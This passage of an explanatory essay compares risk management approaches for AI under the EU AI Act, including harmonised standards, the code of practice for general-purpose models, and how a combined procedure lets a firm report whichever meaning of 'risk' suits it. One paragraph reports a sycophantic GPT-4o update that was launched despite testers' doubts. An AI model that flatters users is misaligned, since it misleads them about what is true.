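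The risk management standard is due on 30 March 2027. If the Commission takes 11 weeks to list it, as it did for EN 18286, providers of recruitment software will have about five and a half months to apply it before the rules take effect. They can start from the draft, but the text may change. They can also show that they comply in some other way, but then they won't be presumed to comply.

### Combined methods for general-purpose models

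The Commission's request for standards does not cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Researchers and regulators have combined the three approaches for these models in other ways.

Ziosi and colleagues use five steps based on ISO 31000: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Guide 51 influences what an assessor does at each step. In planning, for example, ISO 31000 covers the scope, context and criteria, and Guide 51 adds the system's purpose and boundaries, its likely users, and safety goals such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Ziosi and colleagues take particular techniques from IEC 31010.

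This works because ISO 31000's steps don't depend on its definition of risk. An assessor can plan, identify, analyse and evaluate a risk to a child as easily as a risk to a budget. But Ziosi and colleagues omit consultation, monitoring and record-keeping, which run alongside the steps in ISO 31000, to keep their review manageable. Consultation is the part of ISO 31000 that gives outsiders a say, so a company that copied only the five steps would leave it out.

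The review combines the three approaches to organise unsolved problems rather than to assess a model. It sorts the problems by whether scientists disagree, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or companies fail to do what everyone agrees they should. The distinction is useful because more research won't help when a company ignores a method it already knows. The review does not test whether assessors who use the combined method find more risks or prevent more harm.

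The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further because companies can sign it. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers "systemic" risks, which the AI Act defines partly by large-scale effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The chapter therefore mostly covers harm to people outside the company. Developers estimate the probability and severity of that harm and add safeguards, much as safety engineers would.

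The code's rules on responsibility look more like enterprise risk management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses these rules, which require a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and it must promote a healthy risk culture. Large companies have long divided responsibility in a similar way to protect their own objectives.

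OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows what such a division could achieve, although it came out before the code and might not count as a systemic risk. The managers who wanted to launch the update also decided how much weight to give the expert testers' doubts. If the four tasks had been separated, the head of the product might have owned the risk. A safety team would have monitored it and reported the doubts to a board committee, and an auditor would have checked that the reports arrived. The committee might still have approved the launch, but it would have had to decide what to do about the testers' doubts.

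Signing the code doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for harmonised standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament. Companies that sign the code set their own criteria for accepting a systemic risk, so here too they set the limit on a harm that others have defined.

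### Filling gaps or choosing the easiest meaning

The best argument for combining the approaches is that each lacks something the others have. An impact assessor may discover that the hiring tool harms people with career breaks but not know why. A safety engineer can trace the cause and rank the possible controls. Neither can approve the budget for a new model, so someone has to take the finding to the managers who can. A company with three separate procedures may lose the finding at each handover, and a small supplier may not be able to afford three procedures.

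The argument against is that "risk" keeps its three meanings inside the combined procedure, and an organisation can then report whichever result suits it. Suppose the supermarket writes in its annual report that it has assessed the hiring tool and found the risk acceptable:

| Meaning of "risk" | What the chain finds | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on its objectives | Expected cost of $0.2 million, threshold of $0.5 million | Yes |
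| Injury or damage, as in Guide 51 | None | Yes |
| Harm to people, as in the AI RMF | 2,000 wrongful rejections, limit of 200 | No |

A reader would probably assume the statement was about applicants. The chain has not lied, and its managers may not have noticed that they switched meanings.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether a system must pass one assessment or all of them. Suppose a harmful system has a 30% chance of passing each of three assessments, and the results are independent. The chance that it passes at least one is

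1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

and the chance that it passes all three is

0.3³ = 0.027

A company that may choose which result to publish can therefore present about two-thirds of harmful systems as acceptable, compared with fewer than 3% if it must pass all three assessments. But if each assessment wrongly fails 10% of good systems, requiring all three delays 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). Real assessments share data and staff, so their mistakes tend to coincide, which narrows the difference between the two rules.

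Only some combined standards allow this choice. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has to do both assessments but decides how much weight to give each. Under prEN 18228, the supplier couldn't replace harm to applicants with the cost of a lawsuit, because the draft has only one definition of risk, which excludes risks to the organisation itself. The supplier could still choose a generous limit for acceptable risk. The objection is therefore strong against ISO/IEC 42001 but weaker against the European draft, where the choice of limit is the larger problem.

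Using the same words consistently would help with both. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) built a machine-readable vocabulary of AI risk so that companies and authorities can exchange information about it. They drew on the Act and on ISO standards, including ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, and they warn that the terms in the European standards may not be fully consistent with the Act. A shared vocabulary makes it easier to see who suffers a given consequence, but it may hide the difference between a "legal claim" and a "wrongful rejection" if its users record both under the same heading. The supermarket could avoid the confusion without any software by writing "risk to applicants" or "risk to the company" wherever it now writes "risk".

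Certificates alone can't settle the argument. An auditor who certifies the supermarket under ISO/IEC 42001 confirms that it has a working management system, not that its hiring tool treats applicants fairly. A better test would be to compare each company's impact assessments with its risk registers, count the harms that appear only in the assessments, and check whether the company did anything about them.
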